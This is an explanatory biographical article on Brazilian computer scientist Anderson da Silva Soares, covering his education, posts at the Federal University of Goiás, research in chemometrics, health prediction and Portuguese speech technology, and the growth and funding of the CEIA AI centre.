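# Anderson da Silva Soares: professor at the Federal University of Goiás and co-founder of its AI centre, CEIA

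## Who is Anderson Soares, where did he train and what posts has he held?

Anderson da Silva Soares is a Brazilian computer scientist and a professor at the Federal University of Goiás (UFG), a public university in Goiânia, in central-west Brazil. He is known mainly through the university's Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence (CEIA), which he helped found in 2019. The centre develops AI systems with companies and public bodies and had more than a thousand researchers by August 2026, according to Borges (2026), in *UFG amplia aposta em inteligência artificial*. Soares also coordinates UFG's undergraduate degree in artificial intelligence, which the university describes as the first in Brazil.

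In June 2026 Soares spoke at the opening of the Brasília Summit, which a Brasília newspaper ran with the business group Lide. Strickland (2026), in *Professor destaca papel da IA para ampliar competitividade do Brasil*, introduced him as "professor and founder" of CEIA. In July the state of Goiás gave its highest honour to him and his colleague Telma Woerle de Lima Soares, as Campos (2026) reported in *Diretores do CEIA da UFG recebem Ordem do Mérito Anhanguera*. In August the Goiás newspaper O Popular reported that he had come first in the AI category of a ranking of influential Brazilians.

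Soares teaches in UFG's Institute of Informatics (INF), the computing department, which also houses CEIA. INF's management plan for 2025 to 2029, *Plano de Gestão* (Instituto de Informática da UFG, 2025), lists 77 professors, 24 technical and administrative staff and more than 1,800 students. The institute offers four undergraduate degrees: computer science, which dates from 1984, software engineering and information systems, which both began in 2009, and AI, which took its first students in 2020. CEIA uses INF's professors, students, buildings and governing councils, so the same person can hold a teaching post in the department and another post at the centre. This is one reason the titles in press coverage are hard to match up.

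Research into a Brazilian academic's career usually starts with the Lattes CV, a standard public CV that researchers write and update themselves on a federal platform. Some summaries are labelled as self-reported. Ifes, a federal institute in the state of Espírito Santo, reproduces one professor's summary with the words "Texto informado pelo autor" ("text supplied by the author"). A Lattes CV is good evidence of what a researcher claims and of the order in which a career unfolded. Anyone can check the degrees and publications against a library catalogue or a journal. Leadership posts are harder to check, because there may be no public document confirming a title such as "head of the laboratory", and an old title stays on the page until the researcher removes it.

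### Education

Soares comes from Catalão, a city in Goiás, according to a 2021 article in O Popular. An online aggregator's copy of his CV lists a 2005 undergraduate degree in computer engineering from the Pontifical Catholic University of Goiás, a 2007 master's in electrical engineering from the University of São Paulo, and a 2010 doctorate in electronic and computer engineering from the Technological Institute of Aeronautics (ITA), an engineering school in São José dos Campos, in the state of São Paulo.

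Two papers that Soares published in the *Journal of the Brazilian Chemical Society* in 2010 support his CV's account of his time at ITA, as both give an ITA address for him. *Improving the computational efficiency of the successive projections algorithm* (Soares, Galvao Filho and colleagues, 2010) describes a faster calculation for analysing wheat samples with near-infrared light. *Multi-core computation in chemometrics* (Soares, Galvão and colleagues, 2010) applies multi-core processors to similar chemical data. Soares's address in the second paper combines ITA's computer science and electronic engineering divisions, which fits a doctorate that joins the two subjects.

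An author's address shows where he was working, but not which degree he received or when. He certainly had the title of doctor by April 2014, when a student at UFG submitted Jorge (2014), *Algoritmo Evolutivo Multi-Objetivo de Tabelas para Seleção de Variáveis em Calibração Multivariada*, with "Dr. Anderson da Silva Soares" as supervisor. The CV is almost the only evidence for the degrees of 2005 and 2007. It has slight support from *Anderson da Silva Soares*, his entry in an online index of computer science authors, where the first papers date from 2007, the year he finished the master's.

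Roberto K. H. Galvão, of ITA's electronic engineering division, co-authored both 2010 papers with Soares. Doctoral students often publish with their supervisors, so he is a natural candidate for Soares's supervisor, but co-authorship alone does not establish it. Arlindo Galvão Filho, now a director at CEIA, co-authored the wheat paper and is listed on it at the same ITA address. South Summit's *Arlindo Galvão*, a speaker biography for a technology conference, also lists ITA and UFG in his education. Soares and Galvão Filho were therefore working together at least nine years before the centre was founded.

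### Posts at UFG

Soares became a professor at UFG in 2011, the year after his doctorate. The dates of his earlier posts there come from his own CV, and most of the later ones come from newspapers and INF. His title at CEIA varies between sources and even within O Popular, which called him the centre's coordinator in 2021 and its scientific coordinator in a later article, with no year given, for Brazil's national science day, 8 July. The article's figure of more than 800 researchers at CEIA fits 2025 better than 2026, since Campos counted more than 1,100 two weeks after the holiday in 2026.

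| Date | Post or title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2011 | Professor at UFG | His own CV; Jorge had him as supervisor there in April 2014 |
| 2014 to 2016 | Co-head of the computer science doctorate | His own CV |
| Since 2015 | Head of Deep Learning Brasil, a UFG research laboratory | His own CV |
| 2019 | Co-founder of CEIA | Strickland; Campos |
| 2021 | Coordinator of CEIA | O Popular |
| July, probably 2025 | Scientific coordinator of CEIA | O Popular |
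| September 2025 | Coordinator of the AI bachelor's degree | Instituto de Informática da UFG |
| July 2026 | Founder and director of CEIA, with Telma Woerle de Lima Soares | Campos |

The doctoral programme that Soares is listed as co-heading from 2014 to 2016 must have been the one INF ran jointly with the Federal University of Mato Grosso do Sul (UFMS) from 2010 to 2019, because INF had no doctorate of its own in those years. INF's graduate programme began in 2004 with only a master's degree, and its independent doctorate opened in 2019. The "co-" may simply reflect that two universities shared the programme. Soares certainly taught in it, and he advised de Paula's doctoral thesis there, *Variable Selection in Multivariate Calibration considering Non Decomposability Assumption* (2018), with Clarimar José Coelho as co-adviser. The coordinator of INF's graduate programme in 2025 was a different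 professor, Fabrízzio Soares, and a reader of the department's documents could easily confuse the two.

Soares has led Deep Learning Brasil, a laboratory that researches neural networks, since 2015. The laboratory is four years older than CEIA, which UFG created with the state government and companies.

His post as coordinator of the AI degree is the best documented, because INF published it in a plan that the department's governing council approved. He shares the running of the degree with others. Cedric Luiz de Carvalho chairs its *núcleo docente estruturante*, the group of professors that looks after the curriculum, and Telma Woerle de Lima Soares coordinates student internships. When INF wrote the plan, the AI degree was still going through the formal recognition process, which the department's three older computing degrees had completed.

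Soares has continued to do research alongside these duties. In June 2025, UFG's academic management system listed him as coordinator of several funded projects (UFG, 2025). One dealt with the efficiency of training large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on different types of graphics processor. By 2025, an index of computer science authors listed at least 72 of his papers.

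His exact academic grade is less clear than his posts. The two highest grades for professors at Brazilian federal universities are *associado* and, above it, *titular*. To become *titular*, a candidate must defend a written account of their career, or a new thesis, before a special committee. English has no settled equivalents for these grades. "Full professor" can translate *titular*, but some CVs use it for anyone with a permanent full-time post, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of grade. In Portuguese, Strickland calls Soares "professor" and O Popular calls him "professor doutor", which means a professor with a doctorate. Neither term is a grade, so the evidence shows only that he is a professor at UFG.

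### His place in the leadership of CEIA

In 2021 O Popular described Soares as "at the head" of CEIA, but the September 2025 plan of the Instituto de Informática da UFG lists Telma Woerle de Lima Soares as the centre's director and Anderson Soares only as coordinator of the AI degree. Borges, who interviewed her about the centre's expansion in August 2026, calls her its executive director.

Either the top post passed from Soares to her between 2021 and 2025, or the centre split one job into two as it grew. The title of scientific coordinator suggests the second, with an executive director running the organisation and Soares guiding its research. This is an inference, and the 2026 press coverage does not repeat the title. Campos instead calls the pair "founders and directors" of CEIA, but her article marked their joint honour, and she may have used one phrase for two people with different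 jobs. INF's list is better evidence of who formally directs the centre than a newspaper's description of a prize.

The title "coordinator" is no safer a guide, because Soares is not the only person who has been called that. In November 2025 a committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies held a seminar in Goiânia on PL 2338/2023, the main bill to regulate AI. *Informação Técnica*, the summary that Carneiro and Fernandes wrote for the committee, describes the first speaker, Eliomar Araújo de Lima, as "professor and coordinator" of CEIA. Two months earlier, INF had listed Telma Woerle de Lima Soares as director, but Araújo de Lima had probably not replaced anyone. A centre with hundreds of staff and more than a hundred projects is likely to have several coordinators, and Carneiro and Fernandes, who are legislative advisers, had little reason to record which kind he was.

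Strickland calls Soares the centre's founder, but Campos names two founders. OECD's *Celso Goncalves Camilo*, a speaker biography for an event of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, lists a third person, Celso Camilo, as a co-founder. Camilo is an associate professor at UFG who has also been undersecretary for information technology in the state of Goiás and a secretary in the city of Goiânia, where his brief included economic development and technology. Speakers commonly write such biographies themselves, so this one is about as reliable as a Lattes summary, but "co-founder" is still the more accurate word for Soares.

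Arlindo Galvão, Soares's co-author from ITA, is CEIA's director of internationalisation. He also heads AKCIT, INF's centre for immersive technologies such as virtual reality. INF, a university department, calls him AKCIT's "general coordinator", while South Summit, a conference for start-ups and investors, calls him AKCIT's "CEO". Both titles refer to the same job and differ because the audiences do, so different titles don't necessarily mean different posts.

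The most recent sources fully support describing Soares as a professor at UFG and co-founder of CEIA. He is also one of the centre's directors in Campos's loose sense of the word, but its executive director is Telma Woerle de Lima Soares.

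## What has he researched?

Soares first worked on chemical measurement, then on deep learning with company and public data, and since 2021 mainly on speech and language. His entry in the computer science index, *Anderson da Silva Soares*, lists 72 papers. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 26 papers from 2012 to 2017 are about choosing variables or features for a prediction, and 12 of the 27 from 2021 to 2025 are about speech. The periods overlap, since his first paper on Portuguese text appeared in 2018 and his last on variable selection in 2019. The total is approximate because the index lists one speech corpus twice, as a preprint and as a journal article, and leaves out his two 2010 papers in a chemistry journal.

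### Predicting chemistry from light

His early papers are about multivariate calibration, which means predicting a chemical property from many measurements at once. For example, an instrument shines near-infrared light on a wheat sample and records how much the sample absorbs at each of several hundred wavelengths. Chemists measure the protein in a few dozen samples by a slower laboratory method. They then look for an equation that predicts protein content from absorbance, so that they can skip the laboratory method for later samples.

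The usual tool is linear regression, which multiplies each absorbance by a coefficient and adds up the results. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors: b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where each row of X holds one sample's absorbances and y holds the protein figures. The formula works only if XᵀX has an inverse, which it never does when there are more wavelengths than samples. In that case, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the samples equally well. Even with enough samples, neighbouring wavelengths carry almost the same information, so a small measurement error can change the coefficients a great deal.

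Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory has two wheat samples and readings at three wavelengths. Sample A reads 1.0, 0.4 and 1.4 and contains 10% protein. Sample B reads 1.2, 0.3 and 1.5 and contains 12%. Two equations give the right percentage for both samples. The first multiplies the first reading by ten, and the second subtracts the second reading from the third and multiplies the result by ten. A new sample, C, reads 1.1, 0.5 and 1.4 and contains 11% protein. The first equation predicts 11% and the second predicts 9%, but samples A and B alone give no reason to prefer either equation.

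Variable selection deals with this by using only a few wavelengths and testing each choice on samples not used in the fitting. A string of ones and zeros can represent each choice, with a one for each wavelength used. The table shows four of the seven possible choices in the example.

| Choice | Equation fitted to A and B | Prediction for C | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 × first reading | 11.0% | 0.0 |
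| 010 | 30.4 × second reading | 15.2% | 4.2 |
| 001 | 7.6 × third reading | 10.6% | 0.4 |
| 011 | 10 × third reading − 10 × second reading | 9.0% | 2.0 |

The choice 011 fits samples A and B perfectly but does worse on C than 001, which fits A and B only roughly. A computer can try every choice when there are three wavelengths, but 100 wavelengths give more than 10³⁰ choices, so it has to search selectively.

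A genetic algorithm starts with a random population of these strings, fits a regression for each one and scores it by its prediction error. It keeps the better strings and combines them in pairs, cutting both at the same point and swapping the ends. It also flips an occasional digit at random, then repeats the process over many generations. If two wavelengths are useful only together and sit far apart in the string, the cut will often separate them. Two of Soares's 2016 titles concern this kind of problem, one on the bias of single-cut crossover and the other on the disruption of "building blocks".

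A firefly algorithm treats each candidate as a firefly whose brightness represents the quality of its predictions. Dimmer fireflies move towards brighter ones, which attract them more strongly at short range, and each move includes a small random step to keep the search from settling too early. Soares and his co-authors published several versions, including one in 2014 that ran on a graphics processor, which suits the task because it can fit the regressions for many candidates at the same time.

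In several of the papers, the search has two goals. One is accuracy, and the other is typically to use few wavelengths, which makes an equation easier to interpret and could allow a cheaper instrument. A multi-objective algorithm returns a set of compromises that no other candidate beats on both goals. The applications in the titles include protein concentration (2013), adulterated biodiesel (2015) and pharmaceutical ingredients (2016). In all these searches, one subset of wavelengths could fit the checking samples by luck after thousands of attempts, so a fair test needs another set of samples that the search never used.

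### Diabetes and insurance bills

Soares used neural networks to forecast share prices in a 2007 paper, before he turned to deep learning. Most of his work from 2018 on uses them. The papers' titles cover online recommendations, face recognition for a criminal investigation department, tumour detection and faults in power lines.

In *Predicting Diabetes Disease Evolution Using Financial Records and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), Sousa, Pereira and Soares tried to predict which people with diabetes would soon suffer a serious complication. Earlier systems used medical records with test results, which many health companies in developing countries did not have in a usable digital form. The researchers instead used 327 million payment records from a Brazilian health insurer, covering about 7 million people over five years. Each record has a code from a national list of procedures, medicines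 and materials.

The insurer had no diagnoses, so the team counted people as possible diabetics if they had at least two glycated haemoglobin tests, the standard blood test for diabetes, in less than a year. This identified about 100,000 people, or 5% of the 2 million with more than a year of data. Sousa and colleagues considered this consistent with a national rate of 8.9%, but it is little more than half that rate, so the rule may have missed many diabetics. The team also identified complications from bills for amputations and wound cleaning, operations to reopen blood vessels, and haemodialysis. About 1,900 people in the group had a complication.

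The model first turns each billing code into a list of numbers, using a language-processing method that gives similar numbers to codes that appear in similar contexts. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences, then processes 40 to 500 records from a 12-month period. A self-attention layer gives more weight to the most important records, so an emergency visit can count for more than a box of needles. The final layers produce a risk score.

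The team measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to have a complication than to one who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.83 when predicting 60 days ahead and 0.81 at 240 days. Without self-attention, the same network reached 0.72 and 0.71, so most of the gain over guessing came from the LSTM and the billing data, and self-attention added about 0.1.

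A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a model with this AUC caught 80% of the 1,900 cases and wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else. It would give about 21,000 warnings, of which only 1,520, or 7%, would be right. The team acknowledged that keeping false positives low is difficult and suggested using the model to choose people for a monitoring programme, where a mistaken warning does little harm.

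The press described diabetes software by a UFG doctoral student as "96%" precise. The software may have come out of this project, since the university and the disease are the same, but the 96% figure does not appear in the 2018 paper. The paper's highest result is an AUC of 0.94, which the team was still validating. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, not the share of its warnings that are correct.

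The 0.94 came from a new way of representing dates, which the same three researchers probably described in *Improving Irregularly Sampled Time Series Learning with Dense Descriptors of Time* (Sousa, Pereira and Soares, 2020). Patients visit hospitals at irregular intervals, and a network given only the order of events has no information about the time between them. The method converts each date or hour into a list of values from sine-type waves that another model can take as input. It improved both LSTMs and older machine learning models on two prediction tasks with MIMIC III, a set of hospital records, especially where the timing was very irregular. These results support the method in general but do not confirm the 0.94 on the insurer's data.

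### Speech recognition in Portuguese

Speech recognisers learn from transcribed recordings, and Portuguese had far fewer of these than English. By the first half of 2021, public collections for Brazilian Portuguese held about 574 hours of speech, almost all of it read aloud or prepared in advance.

In *Brazilian Portuguese Speech Recognition Using Wav2vec 2.0*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2021) worked around part of the shortage by starting with a model that had already learned some features of speech from 56,000 hours of audio in 53 languages. Other researchers had trained it without transcripts, by hiding parts of the sound and making the model pick the right missing piece from a set of alternatives. Gris, Soares and their co-authors then trained it further on 437 hours of transcribed Portuguese.

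Gris and colleagues measured the model's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It averaged 12.4% across seven test sets, or 10.5% with a separate language model to correct unlikely word sequences. An older type of network, trained on the same Portuguese data, averaged 41.9%. They believed their model had the lowest error among open models of its kind for Brazilian Portuguese. Its error rate ranged from 5.2% on a set of short read sentences to 24.5% on recorded talks.

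The 2021 speech collections had few of the hesitations, restarts and dropped syllables heard in meetings and phone calls. In *CORAA*, Candido Junior, Casanova and colleagues (2021) released 290.77 hours of recordings, at least 65% of them spontaneous speech, to fill this gap. They combined four existing academic collections, some with tapes from the 1970s, with Portuguese TEDx talks. Between October 2020 and July 2021, 63 people checked or corrected the matches between sound and text. A journal version followed in 2023.

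The CORAA team trained the same kind of model on the new corpus and compared it with the one by Gris and colleagues.

| Test material | Word error rate, Gris model | Word error rate, CORAA model |
|---|---|---|
| CORAA, all speech | 43.7% | 24.2% |
| CORAA, spontaneous speech | 49.2% | 26.5% |
| CORAA, prepared speech | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| Common Voice, read sentences | 13.9% | 20.1% |

Each model did better on the kind of recording it had trained on. Training on the new corpus, CORAA, nearly halved the errors on spontaneous speech, even with about 150 fewer hours of data. The CORAA model did worse on read and prepared speech, so the two collections complement each other.

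Some of the remaining errors came from flaws in the test set. Candido Junior and colleagues examined 938 test clips and found mistakes in the human transcripts of 134. Another 309 had noise, overlapping voices or cut-off words bad enough to discard them. The sample drew heavily on the clips with the highest error rates, so these proportions do not apply to the whole test set, but the problems were serious enough for the team to start revising all of it.

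Soares also worked on the reverse task, turning text into speech. *SC-GlowTTS* (Casanova, Shulby and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses a few seconds of audio to imitate a voice that wasn't in its training data. One network converts the audio into a list of numbers that describe the speaker's voice. A second uses those numbers and the text to produce a spectrogram, a map of the sound's frequencies over time, and a third turns the spectrogram into audio. Listeners rated the best version 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.12 for real recordings.

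The experiments were in English, but the work matters for Portuguese because the system could work with few speakers. When Casanova and colleagues trained the middle network on just 11 voices, it scored 3.71, close to the 3.74 of an older system trained on 98. However, that network had first been trained on many hours of one other voice, and the network that describes speakers had been trained on about 25,000 people. A system for a language with few recordings would still need parts trained on data from elsewhere. Later titles by Soares and others, from 2022 and 2023, concern using synthetic voices as extra training material for speech recognisers.

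### Work from 2025 and 2026

The MuPe Life Stories corpus, which Soares co-authored in 2025, added 365 hours of spontaneous Brazilian speech. He and his co-authors also used it to study whether speech recognisers are biased against particular groups of speakers. A low average error can hide poor results for one group. In CORAA, for example, error rates ranged from 19.4% on TEDx talks to 34.1% on interviews and conversations from the interior of São Paulo state, although background noise probably explains much of the difference.

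*TAGARELA* (Oliveira, Gris and colleagues, 2026) released 8,972 hours of Portuguese podcasts, about 31 times as much audio as CORAA. That was too much to check by hand, so a commercial service transcribed the first 1,000 hours, and the team used those transcripts to train two speech recognisers of different designs. Both recognisers then transcribed the rest, and the team kept the clips where the two transcripts largely agreed. This removes many errors, but not those that both models make.

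The best recogniser trained on the podcasts had a word error rate of 15.2% on a hand-transcribed test set, compared with 20.9% for OpenAI's widely used Whisper Large V3. The comparison favours the first model because it had trained on podcasts from the same collection, while Oliveira and colleagues used Whisper without further training. The result also cannot be compared with CORAA's 24.2%, because the test recordings differ. Men account for about 70% of the audio, which could matter for the kind of bias examined in the MuPe paper.

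The 2025 work on text has a more direct public use. *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (Almada, Mariano and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in an international competition to rewrite messy social media posts as short claims that a fact-checker could look up. Systems do not have to decide whether the claims are true. One Portuguese post said three times that the Dutch health minister worked two hours a day as a cleaner, and added a comment. The correct output was a single sentence stating the claim.

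The competition covered 20 languages, 13 of them with training examples. For those 13, the team's best entries came from training small models on the examples. These models had 60 million to 395 million parameters (adjustable values) and beat the larger general models that the team prompted with a handful of examples. For the other seven languages, the team gave general models written instructions only. It came second in eight languages and third in seven, including Portuguese. Almada and colleagues used general models such as GPT-4o mini, so the small models' advantage was over the systems of early 2025. The scoring rewarded overlap with a reference sentence, and the team did not analyse the kinds of mistakes its systems made.

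### His part in the papers

Soares was first author of both 2010 chemistry papers. He is not first author of any of the later papers described here.

| Paper | Soares's place among the authors | First author's institution |
|---|---|---|
| Sousa and colleagues, 2018 | 3rd of 3 | UFG |
| Sousa and colleagues, 2020 | 3rd of 3 | UFG |
| Casanova and colleagues | 7th of 9 | University of São Paulo |
| Gris and colleagues | 4th of 5 | Federal University of Technology – Paraná |
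| Candido Junior and colleagues | 3rd of 11 | Federal University of Technology – Paraná |
| Almada and colleagues | 7th of 7 | UFG |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 10th of 11 | Federal University of Mato Grosso |

In computing, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the supervisor or head of the laboratory. Soares is listed last on the diabetes and fact-checking papers, which fits that role. The fact-checking paper has four equal first authors, whose university email addresses show that they are current or former UFG students. Soares also supervised Jorge's and de Paula's theses on variable selection, which suggests that he had the same role in the chemistry work.

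His part in the speech papers is harder to judge. They came from a network of universities, and researchers elsewhere led them. CEIA helped fund both 2021 speech recognition papers, so he may have contributed money, computers and staff as well as ideas. It is safer to call him a co-author of CORAA and SC-GlowTTS than to credit him with building them.

According to the CORAA paper, Soares also received a productivity scholarship in technological development from CNPq, Brazil's federal research council. The scholarship is a competitive award for established researchers.

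None of the 72 titles in the index is about AI safety or alignment, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm or pursuing unintended goals. The closest titles are about bias in speech recognition, disinformation and, in a 2024 paper, autonomous navigation with an added security module.

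## How was CEIA built, and how does it work with companies?

CEIA began as a state policy. In 2019, new directors took over Fapeg, the research funding agency of the state of Goiás, and decided to favour applied research and keep skilled people in the state. Fapeg's report on that year, *Consolidação das Ações e Programas dos Orgãos e Entidades* (2021), singles out the new AI centre and sets out a plan to put R$12 million (12 million Brazilian reais) into it. Fapeg paid R$782,000 in 2019, as research scholarships. The planned R$12 million was a large sum for an agency that spent R$17.7 million on its research programme that year, after the state froze R$26.1 million of its budget.

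Fapeg named UFG and the state's development and innovation department as its partners in CEIA. O Popular later described CEIA as an alliance that also included private companies, but Fapeg's account names no founding company. The companies probably joined through research contracts. According to Fapeg's *Ata nº 004/2019* (2019), the minutes of a council meeting on 17 December, the official launch was planned for 19 December. Fapeg's president told the council that CEIA would move into the Centro Cultural Oscar Niemeyer, an arts complex in Goiânia, and might host start-ups there. By October 2021, however, CEIA's main computer was at INF.

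Neither Fapeg document mentions Soares. In 2019 he probably contributed a working team with paying clients, since he already led Deep Learning Brasil, a laboratory that Embrapii describes as "totally financed by private companies".

Embrapii, which uses public money to co-fund research projects between companies and accredited institutes, accredited CEIA in 2020. The centre probably applied through Embrapii's *Chamada Pública 01/2020* (2020), a call for federal universities. Each university could enter one group, which had to be already working with industrial companies. Soares's laboratory met that condition, but it is unclear who prepared UFG's application.

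In October 2021 CEIA inaugurated an Nvidia DGX A100, a R$1.4 million computer for training neural networks. Fapeg and the state attorney general's office, which wanted AI to help with its legal documents, paid for it. Soares, then the centre's coordinator, told O Popular that several contracts had been on hold until the machine arrived and that it was fully booked until mid-2023. He argued that such equipment was too expensive for a single company or institution, so CEIA would buy it and let many use it.

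CEIA has since acquired more machines. O Popular's *Maior uso de IA leva a reforço de data centers em Goiás* reported a total of 12 supercomputers, which will move into a new modular data centre on UFG's Samambaia campus. Eight of them may be the Nvidia B200 machines described in Peq42's blog post *First 8 Latin-American A.I. Super computer to be Built in Goiás, Brazil*, which gives their cost as R$40 million, shared by the state, Fapeg and Embrapii.

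### From a company's problem to a prototype

A project normally starts with something a company wants to improve. Telma Woerle de Lima Soares, the centre's director, told Monteiro (2026, *Projetos do CEIA-UFG devem transformar R$ 118 milhões em investimentos*) that after a first contact, the researchers and the company meet to work out what the company needs and how AI could help. She told Borges that many companies find they must first digitise and prepare their data. For language tasks, the researchers adapt open models such as LLaMA, DeepSeek and Mistral, because training their own large model would cost billions.

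The partners then agree on a budget. Under Embrapii's usual terms, Embrapii pays up to a third of the cost, the company pays at least a third, and the research institute, in this case UFG, covers the rest, mostly with professors' time, laboratories and computers. The shares can differ for small firms and special programmes.

Embrapii's share is a grant that institutes can draw on at any time, without a call for proposals. Companies can use their own money or borrow from public lenders such as BNDES, the national development bank (Embrapii, 2020). The state sometimes adds funding. *Chamada 06/2021 EMBRAPII* (Governo de Goiás, 2021) offered money only to Embrapii units in Goiás, for topics that included autonomous electric vehicles and power distribution.

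A state contract gives an idea of how UFG handles project money. Under *Convênio nº 01/2025* (Secretaria de Estado da Economia de Goiás, 2025), the state's finance department pays R$7.96 million for AI tools to automate its revenue and accounting work. Funape, a private non-profit foundation linked to UFG, receives the money, keeps it in a separate bank account, hires staff and buys equipment, while UFG does the research. Funape must return any unspent money within 30 days of the contract's end.

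Embrapii's 2020 call limited projects to technology readiness levels 3 to 6, on a scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system in everyday use). Level 3 is an experimental proof that an idea works, and level 6 is a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The company therefore usually has to turn the prototype into a product itself. Projects last eight months, a year or up to two years, and most of those CEIA signed in 2026 were still at an early stage in December.

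Under Brazil's 2004 innovation law, the university and the company decide in their contract who owns the results. They can share the rights, or the university can transfer all of them to the company in return for money or another measurable benefit. Ownership can therefore differ from one CEIA product to the next.

UFG lists Soares as coordinator of at least ten projects registered since 2022. One of them, PI07167-2023, dealt with stock and logistics for retailers and is listed as finished in UFG's *Relatório de Projetos de Pesquisa* (2025). The project divided the problem into two tasks, predicting when customers would need new stock and grouping their orders by the products in them.

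A shop that sells 20 bags of rice a day and waits five days for a delivery should reorder when it has 100 bags left, plus a reserve for busy days. The hard part is predicting daily sales, which change with prices, seasons and promotions. Machine learning can help with this.

UFG registered the project in 2023 and listed it as finished by June 2025, which fits the usual duration. The list puts it among funded projects but omits the company, the budget and the owner of the software, so it is unclear whether Embrapii paid a share. A companion report on work in progress, *Relatório de Projetos de Pesquisa* (2025), includes an apparent sequel, also under Soares. Project PI08488-2025 extends "previous results" on retail stock by adding computer vision. This suggests that someone found the first project useful, though not necessarily the same company.

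### The AI degree as a source of staff

CEIA needs many people for this work, and some come from the AI bachelor's degree that Soares coordinates. The degree offers 40 places a year. In October 2021 it had just over 60 students, and more than 90% of them received stipends from companies with projects at CEIA. The stipends averaged R$1,700, presumably a month, or about one and a half times the minimum wage. For about 55 students, they would total roughly R$1.1 million a year, which is small compared with the R$40 million in projects that CEIA had handled in its first two years.

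In return, the companies met possible recruits early. Soares told O Popular that the 33 companies with CEIA contracts had 262 vacancies between them, and that another firm wanted to hire 200 people in Goiânia. He said he knew of nothing similar elsewhere in the world and that the demand sometimes alarmed him. He was also troubled that so many highly skilled jobs were unfilled while so many Brazilians were out of work.

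Sources date the degree to either 2019 or 2020. The university created it in 2019, the year that both O Popular and Soares give, and the first intake was in 2020, according to INF's management plan. UFG's *Ata 14/2024* (2024), the minutes of a meeting that approved a version of the course plan, lists a file number ending in 2019, so the paperwork began that year. The enrolment in October 2021 is also consistent with two intakes of up to 40 students, if some places were unfilled or some students had left.

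### Partners and products

Synkar, a start-up based at CEIA that makes autonomous robots, is one of the centre's longest-standing partners. Synkar and CEIA have collected camera and sensor data from Brazilian streets, because robots trained on foreign streets may make mistakes on local ones. In 2021 Synkar had export contracts for Ireland, Canada, Portugal and Malaysia and planned a first run of 200 vehicles. Its 2026 project with CEIA aims to reduce robots' energy use without reducing their performance.

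Cilia, a technology company that serves car insurers, developed an algorithm that estimates repair costs from photographs of the damage. Borges describes a CEIA platform that does the same job and won an Embrapii prize as the most innovative technology in Brazilian industry. He does not name the company, but the platform is probably Cilia's.

The energy sector is a large customer. CEIA is developing EnergyGPT with Cemig, the power company of the state of Minas Gerais. It is also building an AI platform for the internal processes of Light, which supplies electricity to Rio de Janeiro, and customer service tools for companies in the Enel group. WEG, a maker of electric motors, wants tools for its factories. CEIA is also working with DGS Industrial on a Brazilian Navy vessel that can steer and spot obstacles without a crew. Monteiro reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as analysing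 information, were among the most frequent requests in 2026.

CEIA's figures for its products' results need to be read with caution. One platform finds and tracks public tenders for companies that want to bid. According to the centre, it processed 1.3 billion tenders in 2024 and cut the time spent on the work by 60%. Brazil has about 5,570 municipalities, so 1.3 billion tenders would mean some 640 a day for each of them, and state and federal purchases could not account for such a number. CEIA may be counting individual items or repeated checks of the same notice.

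### Growth since 2019

Most of the figures for the centre's growth come from its own statements. One early set comes from a press text by Recovery, a debt collection company and CEIA client, on the news site SB24Horas. The total of more than R$500 million raised since 2019 appears in both Borges and Paulo (2026) and *Com foco na IA, governo de Goiás anuncia investimento*.

| Date | People | Companies and projects | Money | Source |
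|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 250 | 33 companies | R$40 million in projects | O Popular |
| Undated, probably between 2021 and 2025 | Not given | 45 companies, 4 public bodies | About R$60 million in projects | SB24Horas |
| July, probably 2025 | Over 800 | Not given | Over R$400 million raised | O Popular |
| June 2026 | Over 1,000 | 84 companies | Over R$500 million raised | Paulo; Strickland for companies |
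| July 2026 | Over 1,100 | About 90 active projects | Not given | Campos |
| August 2026 | Over 1,000 | 94 companies, over 300 projects since 2019 | Over R$500 million raised | Borges |
| December 2026 | Over 1,200 | 50 new contracts in 2026 | R$118 million in those contracts | Monteiro |

The R$118 million covers one year's contracts, while the R$500 million is a running total, so the two should not be added. "Raised" probably includes money that funders have promised but not yet paid. Both sums are plausible for UFG, whose *Relato Integrado de Gestão* (2025) reports that it raised R$579 million through research partnerships in 2024 alone.

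The figures of 90 and 300 projects are compatible because Campos counts projects under way and Borges counts all those since 2019. If CEIA starts about 50 projects a year and each lasts just under two years, roughly 90 will be running at any time. A duration of just under two years is near the top of the range Telma Soares gave, but older projects may have lasted longer, and one contract may cover several projects.

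In June 2026 the state's governor, Daniel Vilela, announced another R$78 million for CEIA, to be spent by 2031. Of this, R$40 million will pay for a data centre and a laboratory for autonomous land and air vehicles. The rest covers start-ups, exchanges with foreign researchers and more than 130 scholarships at a time. According to O Popular's *Governo de Goiás investe R$ 78 milhões na expansão de ações*, it also covers research on autonomous agents and advanced reasoning systems. A second article by Paulo (2026), *Com suporte do Ceia, UEG e universidades privadas de Goiás poderão ter*, reported that other universities in Goiás will be able to open AI centres with CEIA's mentoring and use its data centre.

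### Is it the largest in Latin America, and does it reach 70% of Brazilians?

Campos calls CEIA the largest AI research centre in Latin America but cites no ranking and does not say what she is measuring. If she means staff, the result depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. CEIA's 250 people in 2021 included UFG students and researchers at other institutions in Brazil and abroad. INF has only 77 professors, so most of today's 1,200 must be students, hired staff or people from elsewhere. Counting only professors and doctoral students would make the same team look much smaller. CEIA may well be the largest, but confirming that would require counting researchers the same way at every centre.

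Soares made an even larger claim at the Brasília Summit in June 2026. Strickland quotes him as saying that about 70% of Brazil's population uses "some technology that we helped to make". Two months later CEIA gave Borges a figure of more than 152 million users. That is about 71% of Brazil's roughly 213 million people, so it is probably the same estimate.

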